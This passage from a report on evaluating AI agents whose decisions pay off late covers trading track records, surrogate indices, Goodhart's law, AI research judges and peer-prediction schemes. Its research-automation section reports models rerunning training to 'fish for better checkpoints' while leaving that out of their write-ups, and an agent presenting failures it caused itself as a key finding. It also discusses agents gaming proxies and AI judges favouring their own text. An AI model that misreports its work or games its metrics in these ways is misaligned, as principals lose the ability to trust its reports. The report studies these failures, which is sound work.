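A few funds have longer records. Bridgewater, a large hedge fund company, runs AIA Macro, a fund that bases its decisions mainly on machine learning. It began trading for outside clients in July 2024 with almost $2 billion, Fortune (2024) reported. Hedgeweek's *Bridgewater’s Pure Alpha up 18.4% YTD as macro strategy rebounds* dates the strategy to late 2023 and puts its return at 13.2% a year up to September 2026. AIA Macro returned 11.9% in 2025, while Bridgewater's main fund, Pure Alpha, gained 33%, according to Sen of Reuters.

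The fund's 13.2% a year is a good return, but the reports don't give its volatility. If the risk-free rate averaged 4.5%, the fund's volatility would have to be below about 7% for its t-statistic to reach 2 in under three years. At 12% volatility, the t-statistic would be about 1.2.

The Amplify AI Powered Equity ETF has used machine learning to choose US shares since October 2017. Amplify ETFs reports a return of 10.0% a year since the start, but only 4.6% a year over the five years to summer 2026. The S&P 500 rose 10.4% a year, before dividends, over a five-year period ending a few months earlier, according to PortfoliosLab. A gap of that size would leave an investor with about a quarter less money than the index after five years. Yet if the fund's yearly return typically differs from the index's by 8 percentage points, the gap has a t-statistic of only 1.6. The record also combines two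 funds, because an index-tracking fund took over the original, actively managed one in January 2024, according to TradingView's *Amplify AI Powered Equity ETF*.

The formula t = SR × √T gives the Sharpe ratio that an agent would need in each of these tests to reach a t of 2:

| Record | Length | Sharpe ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, first season | Just over two weeks | About 10 |
| HKU Business School contest | Six weeks | 5.9 |
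| Agent Market Arena, when reported | Two months | 4.9 |
| Sealed test by Dehkordi and colleagues | Seven months | 2.6 |
| Bridgewater's AIA Macro | Under three years | 1.2 |
| Amplify AI Powered Equity ETF | Almost nine years | 0.7 |
| FINSABER backtest by Li and colleagues | 20 years | 0.45 |

For comparison, buying and holding Tesla, one of the period's biggest winners, had a Sharpe ratio of 0.63 in Li and colleagues' long backtest.

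### What a short record can support

A principal can learn much more about an agent's risk than about its returns from a few months of trading. Suppose an agent has a yearly volatility of 20% and its principal has three months of daily results. The estimate of its average yearly return has a standard error of 40 percentage points, so the estimate is useless. The estimate of its volatility has a standard error of less than 2 points, so the principal can soon tell whether the agent is taking twice the risk it should. Calm results are less informative, because a strategy that earns small, steady gains by insuring others against a crash looks safe until a crash happens.

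A very high return can be a sign of too much risk. In July 2026 Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that invested in AI companies, told its investors it had gained 439% in six months. Six days later it had to sell much of its portfolio in a hurry. People ran this fund, though they used Anthropic's Claude to help with research. In *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning*, Brown (2026) assumed a very optimistic 40% yearly edge over cash and a volatility of 50%. Even then, a fund that borrowed the ideal amount would make 439% in half a year less than once a century, so such a return pointed to reckless borrowing and luck. *AI-Driven Hedge Fund Spends $49,315 a Day On Claude* (Duprey, 2026) reports that the fund had borrowed as much as four times its own capital. A principal can check an agent's borrowing from its positions on any day, without waiting for a return.

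Gross failure also shows up quickly. GPT 5 lost 59% of its money in Alpha Arena in just over two weeks. Even with a yearly volatility of 100%, bad luck alone would almost never cause such a loss in that time. Either the agent was taking far more risk than that or its decisions were terrible. A principal would have reason to stop it in both cases.

Checking whether an agent obeys its instructions doesn't require waiting for investment results. Someone with a legal duty of care to the people they invest for can set limits on borrowing, the size of any one holding and the markets the agent may use, then check every trade against them. One forbidden trade is enough to show a problem. Wang found that the agents carried out rules reliably. Telling a GPT-based agent to keep more cash cut its share in stocks by 30.3 percentage points, with a cut in all six pairs of runs. Six successes are too few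 for the rule of three, but the exact calculation behind it allows a failure rate of up to 39%. A thousand trades without a breach would lower that limit to 0.3%, provided the trades were varied enough to test the rule.

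## Early measures used in place of late outcomes

A principal can use a list of trades and prices to check an agent's borrowing on any day, but few other tasks produce a comparable record. A firm that has an agent choose its suppliers or staff can instead look for an early proxy, which medicine and statistics call a surrogate. The firm might judge a supplier by its first three months of deliveries instead of two years of deliveries, or an employee by a training test instead of two years of work.

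A proxy doesn't have to be very accurate to be worth using. The firm in the earlier example, whose agent was equally likely to be good or bad, lost $52,000 on average if it delegated with a 104-week lag. Suppose it finds a proxy that is available after 26 weeks and classifies the agent correctly four times in five. If the firm drops the agent when it fails on the proxy and otherwise waits for the real outcomes, delegating is worth about $47,000 on average, even though the firm will sometimes drop a good agent or keep a bad one. But the firm can only measure the proxy's accuracy on cases whose late outcomes it already knows.

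### When predicting the outcome is not enough

In the 1980s, extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles looked to cardiologists like a good proxy for sudden death after a heart attack. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that many patients have these beats, which can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation. The heart then quivers and stops pumping. Drugs such as flecainide and encainide suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to prevent deaths too.

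The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began in 1987 to test whether suppressing extra heartbeats with drugs reduced deaths, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*. It randomised only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, as *Mortality and morbidity in patients receiving encainide, flecainide, or placebo* (1991) describes, so the drugs had already succeeded on the early measure in every patient compared. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on flecainide or encainide had died (8.3%), against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) reported. Arrhythmia caused 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo.

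Lane and Tinker (2017), in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, describe similar results for a third drug, moricizine. One proposed explanation is that the drugs slowed the electrical signal through the heart muscle, making it easier for the signal to circle back and start a dangerous rhythm. The drugs reduced the extra beats, but they also had an effect that counting those beats could not show.

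The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter requirement for a proxy in 1989. A proxy meets the *Prentice condition* if, for anyone who already knows the early measure, knowing the treatment does not improve a forecast of the late outcome. In symbols:

W ⊥ Y | S, X

Here W is the treatment, Y the late outcome, S the early measure and X whatever the forecaster knew about the case beforehand. The sign ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". The condition did not hold for the arrhythmia drugs. Patients who took them had fewer extra beats but died more often, so a forecast of survival had to account for the drug as well as the number of extra beats.

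Suppose a hiring agent picks one new employee and a recruiter picks another, and the two have the same training score and background. The condition requires that knowing who picked whom would not change a forecast of how long each will stay. An agent that favours people who test well but get bored easily would fail it. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) splits the condition into two requirements. The treatment must affect the late outcome only through the early measure, and no hidden factor may influence both the early measure and the late outcome.

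### Building a surrogate index

A single early measure rarely captures every way a decision affects the outcome. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measures into one prediction of the late outcome. The method needs two datasets. The first comes from an experiment and records the treatment and the early measures, but is too recent to include late outcomes. The second is historical and records the early measures and late outcomes, but not the treatment.

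The analyst first uses the historical data to estimate the average late outcome for people with early measures s and background x. This is the surrogate index:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

The analyst then calculates μ for everyone in the experiment. If the experiment assigned the treatment at random, the estimated effect is a simple difference:

effect = average μ of the treated group − average μ of the untreated group

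Suppose a firm randomly gives half its vacancies to a hiring agent and half to its recruiters. In its old records, workers stayed on average 0.1 months longer for each extra point on the training test and 0.5 months less for each day of absence in the first quarter. The agent's hires score 6 points higher on average but miss 0.4 more days. An index that weights the two measures by the old figures predicts that the agent's hires will stay 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 months longer. Without the index, managers would have to guess how much a better test score makes up for worse attendance.

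The estimate is correct under three assumptions. The first, *unconfoundedness*, is that the treatment was as good as random among people with the same background, which a randomised experiment guarantees. The second, *surrogacy*, is the Prentice condition. The third, *comparability*, is that the same early measures and background go with the same late outcomes in both sets of data. This could fail if changing jobs has become easier since the firm kept its old records, because a high test score may now predict a shorter stay than it did then. The firm can't test the second or third assumption with these data, because it never sees the treatment and the late outcome for the same person.

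Athey and colleagues could test early measures against late outcomes using a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work, because a randomised trial had followed the participants for nine years. In Riverside County, the programme raised average quarterly employment over those nine years by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set aside the later Riverside data and built an index of early employment, earnings and welfare payments from data on 13,725 people in three other places.

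| Quarters of data used | Effect on employment so far (points) | Surrogate index's estimate of the nine-year effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

Early gains faded, so treating the first six quarters as typical would have overestimated the effect by more than 80%. The index came within 0.3 points of the true effect and shortened the wait from nine years to eighteen months. It could not shorten the wait further, because after one quarter its estimate was only about a sixth of the true effect.

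With six quarters of data, the Prentice condition held up well. Knowing who had received the treatment changed the forecast by only 0.4 points, which chance could easily explain. Comparability failed, because employment was 1.1 points lower in Riverside than elsewhere among people with the same early record, a gap of three standard errors. A uniform gap would cancel out of the estimate because it lowers both groups' outcomes equally, but a gap that varied with the early record could cause bias.

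The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Without the Prentice condition, the six-quarter data were compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. Without comparability, the range was −7.6 to +19.4. Both ranges include zero, so researchers could not tell in either case whether the programme helped or harmed. Athey and colleagues therefore suggest a public library of indices that researchers have already checked against late outcomes in several studies.

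### How a proxy can have the wrong sign

In the *surrogate paradox*, a treatment improves an early measure that normally goes with better outcomes, yet makes the outcome worse. This happened in the arrhythmia trial because the drugs had an effect that bypassed the early measure. But the paradox can also occur when the treatment affects the outcome only through the early measure. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a streaming service. People with more free time watch more and are more likely to keep their subscription, so in the service's records, extra viewing appears to help retention more than it does.

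An average can also hide a decline among the people whose behavior determines the outcome. Suppose a new recommendation system leads 800 loyal subscribers to watch two more hours a week and 200 wavering ones to watch one hour less. Average viewing, the proxy for retention, rises by 1.4 hours. But if the loyal subscribers would have stayed anyway and 10% of the wavering ones cancel because of the change, the service loses 20 subscribers.

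A proxy can fail because the new treatment differs from the old ones. Athey and colleagues describe a seller whose past adverts were informative, so people who clicked were often interested in buying. A clickbait advert attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product, so clicks no longer predict purchases as they did before. Measuring time on the seller's website as well would reduce the error, because uninterested people tend to leave quickly.

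Extra measurements can also help adjust for hidden factors that affect both early and late outcomes. Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, suggest using test scores from before a job training programme as a rough measure of ability, which may affect both early and late employment. Their method still has to assume that the treatment affects the late outcome only through the early measures. Nobody can estimate any other effect without data that record both the treatment and the late outcome.

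An organisation that has run many experiments can use them to check the link between viewing and retention. Free time cannot affect which group a random draw puts someone in, so if the past experiments that raised viewing also raised retention, free time is not the explanation. In a small experiment, however, chance may put keener subscribers in one group, which raises both viewing and retention there even if the treatment did nothing. Bibaut and colleagues avoid this problem by splitting each experiment's users and comparing viewing in one part with retention in the other.

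### What online platforms have found

Large online platforms are well placed to check proxies, because each runs between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a one-day workshop where 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities discussed how to predict long-run effects from short experiments. Much of the report is informed opinion, supported by published examples where they exist. The experts say that systematic public evidence on how effects change over time is scarce.

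Most of them thought effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run. Microsoft could not find one experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. Changes in size are more common. A Pinterest experiment with notification badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first but by only 2.5% later. At the music service Pandora, the effects of showing more adverts could more than double between two months and a year.

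The reversals that do occur cluster in three areas: content quality, games that push players hard to spend money, and pricing. Facebook gave a random group of users a version of its ranking formula that left out some quality terms, including those that push down clickbait. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months.

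Bing's experience suggests why early measures can mislead about quality. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, people put more effort into refining their searches to complete the same task, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. Anyone who took the early search activity as a sign of satisfaction would have been wrong.

The experts also agreed that the short-run version of the target metric is often hard to improve on as a proxy. For example, viewing in the first two weeks can be used to predict viewing over two months. More elaborate indices are difficult to explain, and managers lose trust in a number when nobody can say why it changed.

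Zhang, Zhao and colleagues checked this kind of proxy at Netflix in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023). The tests compared 1,098 variants of Netflix's personalisation algorithms. The proxy used 14 days of data to predict a daily average over 63 days, and launch decisions based on it matched those based on the full 63 days of data about 95% of the time.

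That figure is high partly because most variants made no detectable difference and would not have launched on either date. The two-month data supported 79% of the launches that the two-week proxy favoured, but the proxy found only 65% of the launches that the two-month data supported. Together these figures imply that roughly one variant in ten deserved a launch, so never launching anything would have matched the two-month decision about 90% of the time. Some agreement is also automatic, since the 63-day average includes the first 14 days. However, the proxy never favoured a variant that was significantly harmful at two months.

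### Choosing whom to offer a discount

The short-run version of a metric can also be a very poor substitute for the long-run version. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) describes a project to help *The Boston Globe* decide which digital subscribers should get a discount. The newspaper wanted to maximise revenue over several years, but a discount reduces revenue immediately. In August 2018 it gave 806 of about 45,000 subscribers, chosen partly at random, an eight-week discount that cut the weekly price from $6.93 to $4.99.

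Yang and colleagues predicted each subscriber's long-run revenue from six months of payments and reading habits, and used the predictions to create a rule for who should get a discount. After 18 months, they compared this rule with one based on actual 18-month revenue. The rule based on predictions earned an estimated $8 less per subscriber, with a 95% confidence interval from $24 less to $5 more, so chance could explain the difference. The two rules gave the same decision for 72% of subscribers.

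A rule based only on short-term revenue did not detectably outperform giving nobody a discount. Nor did an index built from the first month alone, when subscribers were still paying the lower price and nobody could see who would leave once the price went back up. The experts at the workshop allow for this kind of exception, warning that short-run revenue may be a poor proxy where a business has to trade revenue against engagement.

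Choosing whom to target is easier than measuring an effect. The index only needs the correct sign for each type of subscriber, because a discount is worth offering whether it will earn $5 or $50. A small error can reverse the decision only when the true effect is close to zero, so the mistake loses little money. Yang and colleagues use the index to project a gain of $4–5 million over three years from two rounds of discounts. They caution that other kinds of offer might not work as well, even in similar businesses.

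### Why a proxy weakens once an agent optimises it

*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. One reason is that choosing the option with the highest score also selects for error. Suppose an agent scores 100 options on a proxy, and half the variation in the scores reflects real quality while the other half is random error. If both follow a bell curve, about half of the top option's lead over the average will be error. Choosing that option is still much better than choosing at random, but a principal who takes its score at face value will expect about twice the improvement they get.

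Gaming the measure does more damage. One workshop participant described a platform whose past experiments show that engagement after 7 days predicts engagement after 60. In those experiments, people active on day 7 had presumably found something worth coming back for, so many were still active on day 60. The platform then starts sending a notification every seven days. More people open the app on day 7, but they have no new reason to return on day 60, so day-7 engagement no longer predicts day-60 engagement as it did before. In the terms of the surrogate index, the platform's own actions caused comparability to fail.

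A hiring agent could do the same thing without any intention to cheat. If its principal judges it by training scores, it may learn to favour applicants who have practised similar tests. Adding attendance and supervisors' early ratings makes this harder, but an agent that optimises the combined index will look for whatever raises the index most cheaply. An agent that can compare thousands of options is also more likely than a human team to find such a shortcut. (Developers face the same problem when they use proxies as rewards in training.)

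The choice of proxy can also affect which options an agent considers. Bibaut, Kallus and Lal cite evidence from cancer research that scientists may favour treatments with quick results. An agent judged on its results at six months has a similar reason to avoid options whose benefits don't appear until year three.

A principal can limit the damage by keeping some early measures out of the agent's objective and using them only as checks. It also has to keep comparing early measures with late outcomes, ideally using a holdback group, because a measure that predicted late outcomes before the agent started work may not predict them afterwards.

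### From thousands of small tests to a few large decisions

The workshop experts generally agreed that an index works well only for experiments of the same class. An index learned from notification experiments could be very misleading for changes to ranking, and even for notifications it can go out of date. At least one participant thought that broader measures could work across classes. Both views are plausible if what matters is whether the new decision affects the outcome through the same mechanism as the old ones. For example, training scores may predict how long call centre staff stay because people who struggle with the work leave. If engineers leave because other firms offer them more money, the same index would be little use for them.

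People can also apply warnings too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors extended the arrhythmia trial's result to many kinds of heart disease that the trial had not studied.

Most platform evidence also comes from small changes. Teams usually end an ordinary experiment early if its effect is very large, so those that run long enough to test a proxy tend to have modest effects. The experts say the short-run version of a metric may perform poorly for new products and for radical changes to existing ones. A company that replaces its software architecture or main supplier is making that kind of change.

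Platforms can also make up for mistakes in ways that other principals can't. Zhang and colleagues estimate that Netflix could compensate for the good variants its two-week proxy misses by running about 53% more tests, which the shorter cycle makes possible. A company can't compensate for a bad architecture by building 50% more architectures. Netflix also defined "long-term" as 63 days, so the 95% agreement is weak evidence about a proxy for an outcome three years away.

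High-volume hiring and medical triage are closer to the platforms' situation because they involve many similar decisions and eventually produce enough outcomes to test a proxy. Rare decisions produce too few outcomes for such a test, since by the rule of three a firm would need about 60 independent decisions without a reversal to show that its proxy has the wrong sign less than 5% of the time. At four major supplier contracts a year, that would take 15 years, plus the feedback lag.

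For such decisions, the safest early measure is one that is part of the outcome. If a new supplier delivers a third of its parts late during the first quarter, the firm has already suffered the delays and can count them against the agent's choice without a statistical model. Three months of punctual deliveries are also a benefit, but they are weak evidence of how the supplier will perform during a steel shortage.

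## Judging a decision before its outcome: experts, AI judges and research direction

A buyer who has lived through two steel shortages may know more about how a supplier will behave in the next one than its first three months of deliveries can reveal. A principal can ask such an expert, or another AI system, to review an agent's choice before acting on it. The reviewer can't see the result, so they assess things that tend to go with good results, such as whether the plan is feasible and whether the evidence supports it. Their verdict is really a forecast, and the way to find out what it is worth is to compare many such verdicts with what happened later. (Reviewers have to give the verdicts beforehand, because knowing the result colours their opinion of the decision.)

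Research direction has the longest lag of the five tasks, but it also has some of the best evidence on whether a decision can be judged before its outcome. This is because a small AI research project takes only a few months, and AI developers badly want to know which ideas deserve expensive computing time. Most of this evidence is about whether an experiment works, which is a much easier question than whether a direction was worth ten years of work.

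### What reviewers miss before anyone tries an idea

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas that expert reviewers had already scored. The ideas were new ways of prompting language models. The study randomly assigned 19 researchers an idea from a human expert and 24 an idea from an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the method. Each spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper, which four or five reviewers scored without knowing where the idea came from.

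| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before they were carried out and lower on all four afterwards, although 43 projects are too few to rule out chance as the cause of the final gap. The AI ideas' scores also fell significantly further on every measure, so a funder who had chosen them based on the first reviews would have been disappointed.

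The first reviews were little help in choosing between ideas from the same source either. The correlation between overall scores before and after was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. For excitement about the AI ideas it was −0.32, so the ideas that had most excited reviewers tended to do worse. But with only 24 AI ideas, a measured correlation of −0.09 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.5 to 0.3, so the reviews may have had modest value.

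Si and colleagues looked for the cause in the reviewers' comments. Before the experiments, reviewers often took success for granted. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Once there were results, nearly all reviewers considered whether the method had worked, and they also noticed weak comparisons and high running costs that they had overlooked in the plans. Some of the AI plans were also less practical than they looked. One relied on a dataset that did not exist. Six proposed having people rate the results, and one reviewer had been excited by that part of the plan. The researchers used automatic ratings instead to save time and money. Leaving out those six ideas did not change the conclusions.

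The later scores are still opinions. The effectiveness score is the closest to an outcome, because it is based on whether the method beat its competitors in the experiments. Nobody knows yet which of the 43 projects will matter to other researchers.

### Predicting which of two ideas will work

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked the narrower question of which of two methods for the same purpose will win on more benchmarks. They took pairs of methods from conference papers, each compared on at least three benchmarks, and had a language model describe the methods without the results. They then trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 further on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for searching earlier papers.

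The resulting system picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 picked it in 52% with the same search tool, and other leading models of the time did about as badly. All of these models had general knowledge of AI research, so the system's ability to judge ideas came largely from training on thousands of past results.

Human experts did no better than the untrained models. Wen and colleagues gave 45 harder pairs to 25 researchers, with five judging each pair. The majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the system on 29 (64.4%). Even the best researcher on each topic, picked with hindsight, would have brought the total to only 27. With so few pairs, the system's true accuracy on pairs like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 77%. The researchers also spent an average of nine minutes on each judgement, much less than anyone would spend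 deciding what to work on for a year.

The hardest test used 33 comparisons from unpublished projects, where the system had to predict whether a new idea would beat an existing method. It got 21 right, and someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in twelve. Coin tossing may also be too low a baseline, because if 60% of new ideas fail to beat the existing method, a judge who always predicts failure will be right 60% of the time.

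The system also gives no reasons. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering, accuracy fell back to 48%. A principal who uses the more accurate version can therefore judge it only by its record, which may partly reflect superficial cues. Wen and colleagues tested 289 such cues, including whether an idea was more mathematical. On average, the system was right 81% of the time when the winning idea showed more of the feature and 69% of the time when it did not. This gap shows a bias, though 69% is still well above chance.

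More recent work supports the importance of past results. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small models trained on public rankings of methods could match or beat much larger ones at this kind of forecast, but it did not test whether the models help anyone choose what to work on. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used records of more than 2,600 experiments from nine research settings, which required more than 171,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. Giving a model lessons from past experiments in the same setting raised the rank correlation between its predictions and the results by 0.27. (A rank correlation is 1 when the predicted order is right and 0 when it is unrelated to the true order.) Agents that used these predictions to decide which experiments to run improved their best gain by 15.8%,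 or by 11.6% when the lessons came from other settings.

So knowledge carries over, at least between kinds of AI experiment whose results arrive quickly. A firm could build a similar judge for hiring if it had thousands of past hires with known results, but then it would be relying on a track record again. No comparable collection of results exists for research directions that take twenty years to produce them.

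### Agents that have to judge their own research

An agent in charge of a research project must also decide when a result is good enough and when to give up. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 each paper's central question, six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing time for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for the conference.

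One paper got 2 out of 6 and the other got 1, both clear rejections. The agents had handled all the engineering, and their first hypotheses were similar to the authors' starting hypotheses. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests that could not have shown whether the ideas worked. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to a method after five. Another run, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions, failed in much the same ways.

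The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. But they had spent months on the same question and knew the results of their own experiments, so their judgement is closer to an outcome than an ordinary review is. Ordinary reviews are unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues recount that when NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun.

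The agents could also consult AI reviewers. The built-in reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the criticisms that the human experts later made, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the work. An outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight.

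Kirgis and colleagues point out that they can't tell whether the stricter AI reviewer was a good judge, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. Finding out would require testing it on good papers too. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI-written reviews concentrated on technical validity and neglected novelty, compared with expert reviews, which is a serious gap when the task is to choose a research direction.

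*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test with a firmer standard. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a better way of training a language model. Epoch compared their results with those of a recent human-invented method that neither had seen, which trains a model to learn from its own mistakes. After adjustments for slower training and lucky runs, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, while Fable 5's method did not help.

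The write-ups made the work look better than that. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, which misleads in the same way as backtesting a hundred worthless strategies and showing only the best one. While working, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol did not mention its own. A reviewer who had only the reports could easily have approved both methods. Checking the raw list of runs takes longer than reading the reports, but it doesn't require waiting for the outcome.

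Newer models had probably learned about the human method from their training data. One of them, Claude Fable 5.1, began to implement it but gave up after several failed experiments. The method was already known to work, so giving up was clearly a mistake. If the method had been new, dropping it would have looked like sensible research, and nobody would have found out what the agent had missed.

Epoch found similar weaknesses when it gave models tasks from its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average and did worse where a task called for judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Hong tested six models, including newer ones, in *How good are Fable 5.2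 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), and none met the standard for employees.

Some AI judges also score their own writing higher than human judges do. An agent with this bias is a poor judge of whether it should redo its work. Using a second copy of the model as the reviewer may not help, because the copy may have the same bias. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, an earlier study, found that training models to be better or worse at recognising their own text changed how much they favoured it, which suggests that the recognition causes the bias. Swapping the authorship labels shown to a model sometimes reversed its preference. Hiding the labels is therefore worth doing, but a model may still recognise its own style.

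### Looking for contradictions between forecasts

Even when there are no outcomes to compare a judge's forecasts with, a principal can check whether the forecasts contradict one another. Suppose an agent gives these chances for the next two years of a supplier contract:

- the supplier raises its prices: 30%
- the supplier delivers more than a tenth of its parts late: 25%
- at least one of these happens: 20%

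The last statement is true whenever the price rises, so the last figure must be at least 30%. It can't be more than 55%, the sum of the other two.

One way to measure the contradiction is to imagine that the agent must bet at its own odds. You buy a ticket from it for $0.20 that pays $1 if at least one of the two things happens, and sell it a ticket for $0.30 that pays $1 if prices rise, which puts you $0.10 ahead. If prices rise, the two payouts cancel out. If only the deliveries are late, you collect another $1. The agent loses at least $0.10 whatever the supplier does, and you can work this out on the day it makes the forecasts. At least one of the two figures must also be wrong by 5 percentage points or more.

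The simplest check is to ask the same question in a different form. Wen and colleagues presented every pair of ideas in both orders and counted the answer as wrong if the model's choice changed. Under this rule, a model that guessed at random each time would score 25% instead of 50%. A model that scores near 50% could therefore have some real ability but be easily swayed by the order.

Forecasts should also be consistent over time. If an agent's estimates of whether new employees will succeed rise by an average of three points a month, it could have predicted the rise and should have started higher. This test is useful when outcomes take years because it needs only a few months of revised forecasts. But it needs many separate cases, because one piece of news about the job market could move all the estimates.

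A set of forecasts must pass all these checks to be right, but it can pass them all and still be badly wrong. An agent that has never considered a steel shortage might give the supplier a 5% chance of raising prices, a 5% chance of late deliveries and an 8% chance of at least one of them. These forecasts are consistent with one another, but all three may be far too low. The first agent could likewise remove its contradiction by changing 20% to 30%, but its new forecast would still be much too low if the true figure were 60%.

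### Paying reviewers to agree with each other

*Peer prediction* uses other people's answers in place of the missing outcome. Several reviewers judge the same question separately, and each one's pay depends on how their answer compares with the others'. The hard part is setting the payments so that honesty is an *equilibrium*, meaning that each reviewer does best by answering honestly if the others do too.

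Paying reviewers a fixed sum for agreeing with each other can discourage honest reviews. Suppose 90% of research plans are sound, and each reviewer independently judges a plan correctly 80% of the time. Because most plans are sound, a reviewer who thinks a plan is bad should still expect a 62% chance that a colleague will approve it. The reviewer can therefore expect to earn more by hiding their doubts and approving the plan.

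The remedy is to pay more for agreeing on an unusual answer. Here reviewers call a plan good 74% of the time and bad 26% of the time. Let two reviewers who both say "good" earn 1/0.74 = $1.35 each, and two who both say "bad" earn 1/0.26 = $3.85 each. The expected payments are then:

| Reviewer's real opinion | If they say "good" | If they say "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | $1.06 | $0.83 |
| Bad | $0.83 | $1.48 |

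Honesty now pays better in both cases, and nobody needs to know whether the plan was any good.

*Reciprocal scoring* applies the idea to numerical forecasts. Two groups answer the same question, and each forecaster earns more the closer their answer is to the other group's median. If a forecaster believes the other group is honest and competent, their best prediction of its median is their own best estimate of the truth.

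In a *self-resolving market*, people give forecasts one after another, each seeing the earlier ones, and the market closes at a random moment. The last forecast then takes the place of the outcome, and everyone except the last few earns money according to how close they came to it. This works because of a rule about expectations. If Y is the outcome, I₁ is what you know, and I₂ is what a later forecaster knows, which includes everything you know, then

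E[ E(Y | I₂) | I₁ ] = E(Y | I₁)

Your best guess of what a better-informed person will conclude is your own current estimate. Suppose you put the chance of success at 40%, and the next person will run a test and then say either 70% or 20%. To be consistent, you must give the 70% answer a probability of 0.4, since 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%. Any forecast other than 40% would lower your expected pay.

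Honesty is not the only equilibrium, though. If every reviewer approves every plan, nobody gains by objecting. A bigger problem for this report's five tasks is that reviewers may honestly make the same mistake. If one reviewer understands a flaw that only 10% of the others would notice, then under the earlier payments of $1.35 and $3.85, reporting it earns that reviewer an average of $0.38, while approving the plan earns $1.22. The best-informed reviewer therefore has the most reason to keep quiet. In a self-resolving market, the equation above no longer applies once the last forecaster knows less than you do.

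Agreement among experts can be weak evidence that they are right. In Wen and colleagues' study, each expert agreed with the majority of their group of five 75% of the time, but the majority was right on fewer than half of the pairs. The 75% also overstates how much the experts agreed, because each expert's own vote counted toward the majority. Five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time.

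Agreement among reviewers is good evidence when their errors are independent, which is especially hard to achieve with AI reviewers. Running fifty copies of one model costs very little but adds little evidence. Models from different companies are better, though much of their training data overlaps. Giving reviewers different evidence probably helps more. For example, one could see a supplier's accounts while another talks to its former customers.

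A principal can also mix in old cases whose outcomes are known and pay reviewers for accuracy on those. If reviewers can't tell which cases are old, they have a reason to report a flaw even when they expect other reviewers to miss it. The principal needs about 100 old cases to distinguish a reviewer who is right 60% of the time from one who is guessing. The old cases also have to resemble the new ones, because a reviewer who judged suppliers accurately when steel was plentiful may not do so during a shortage.

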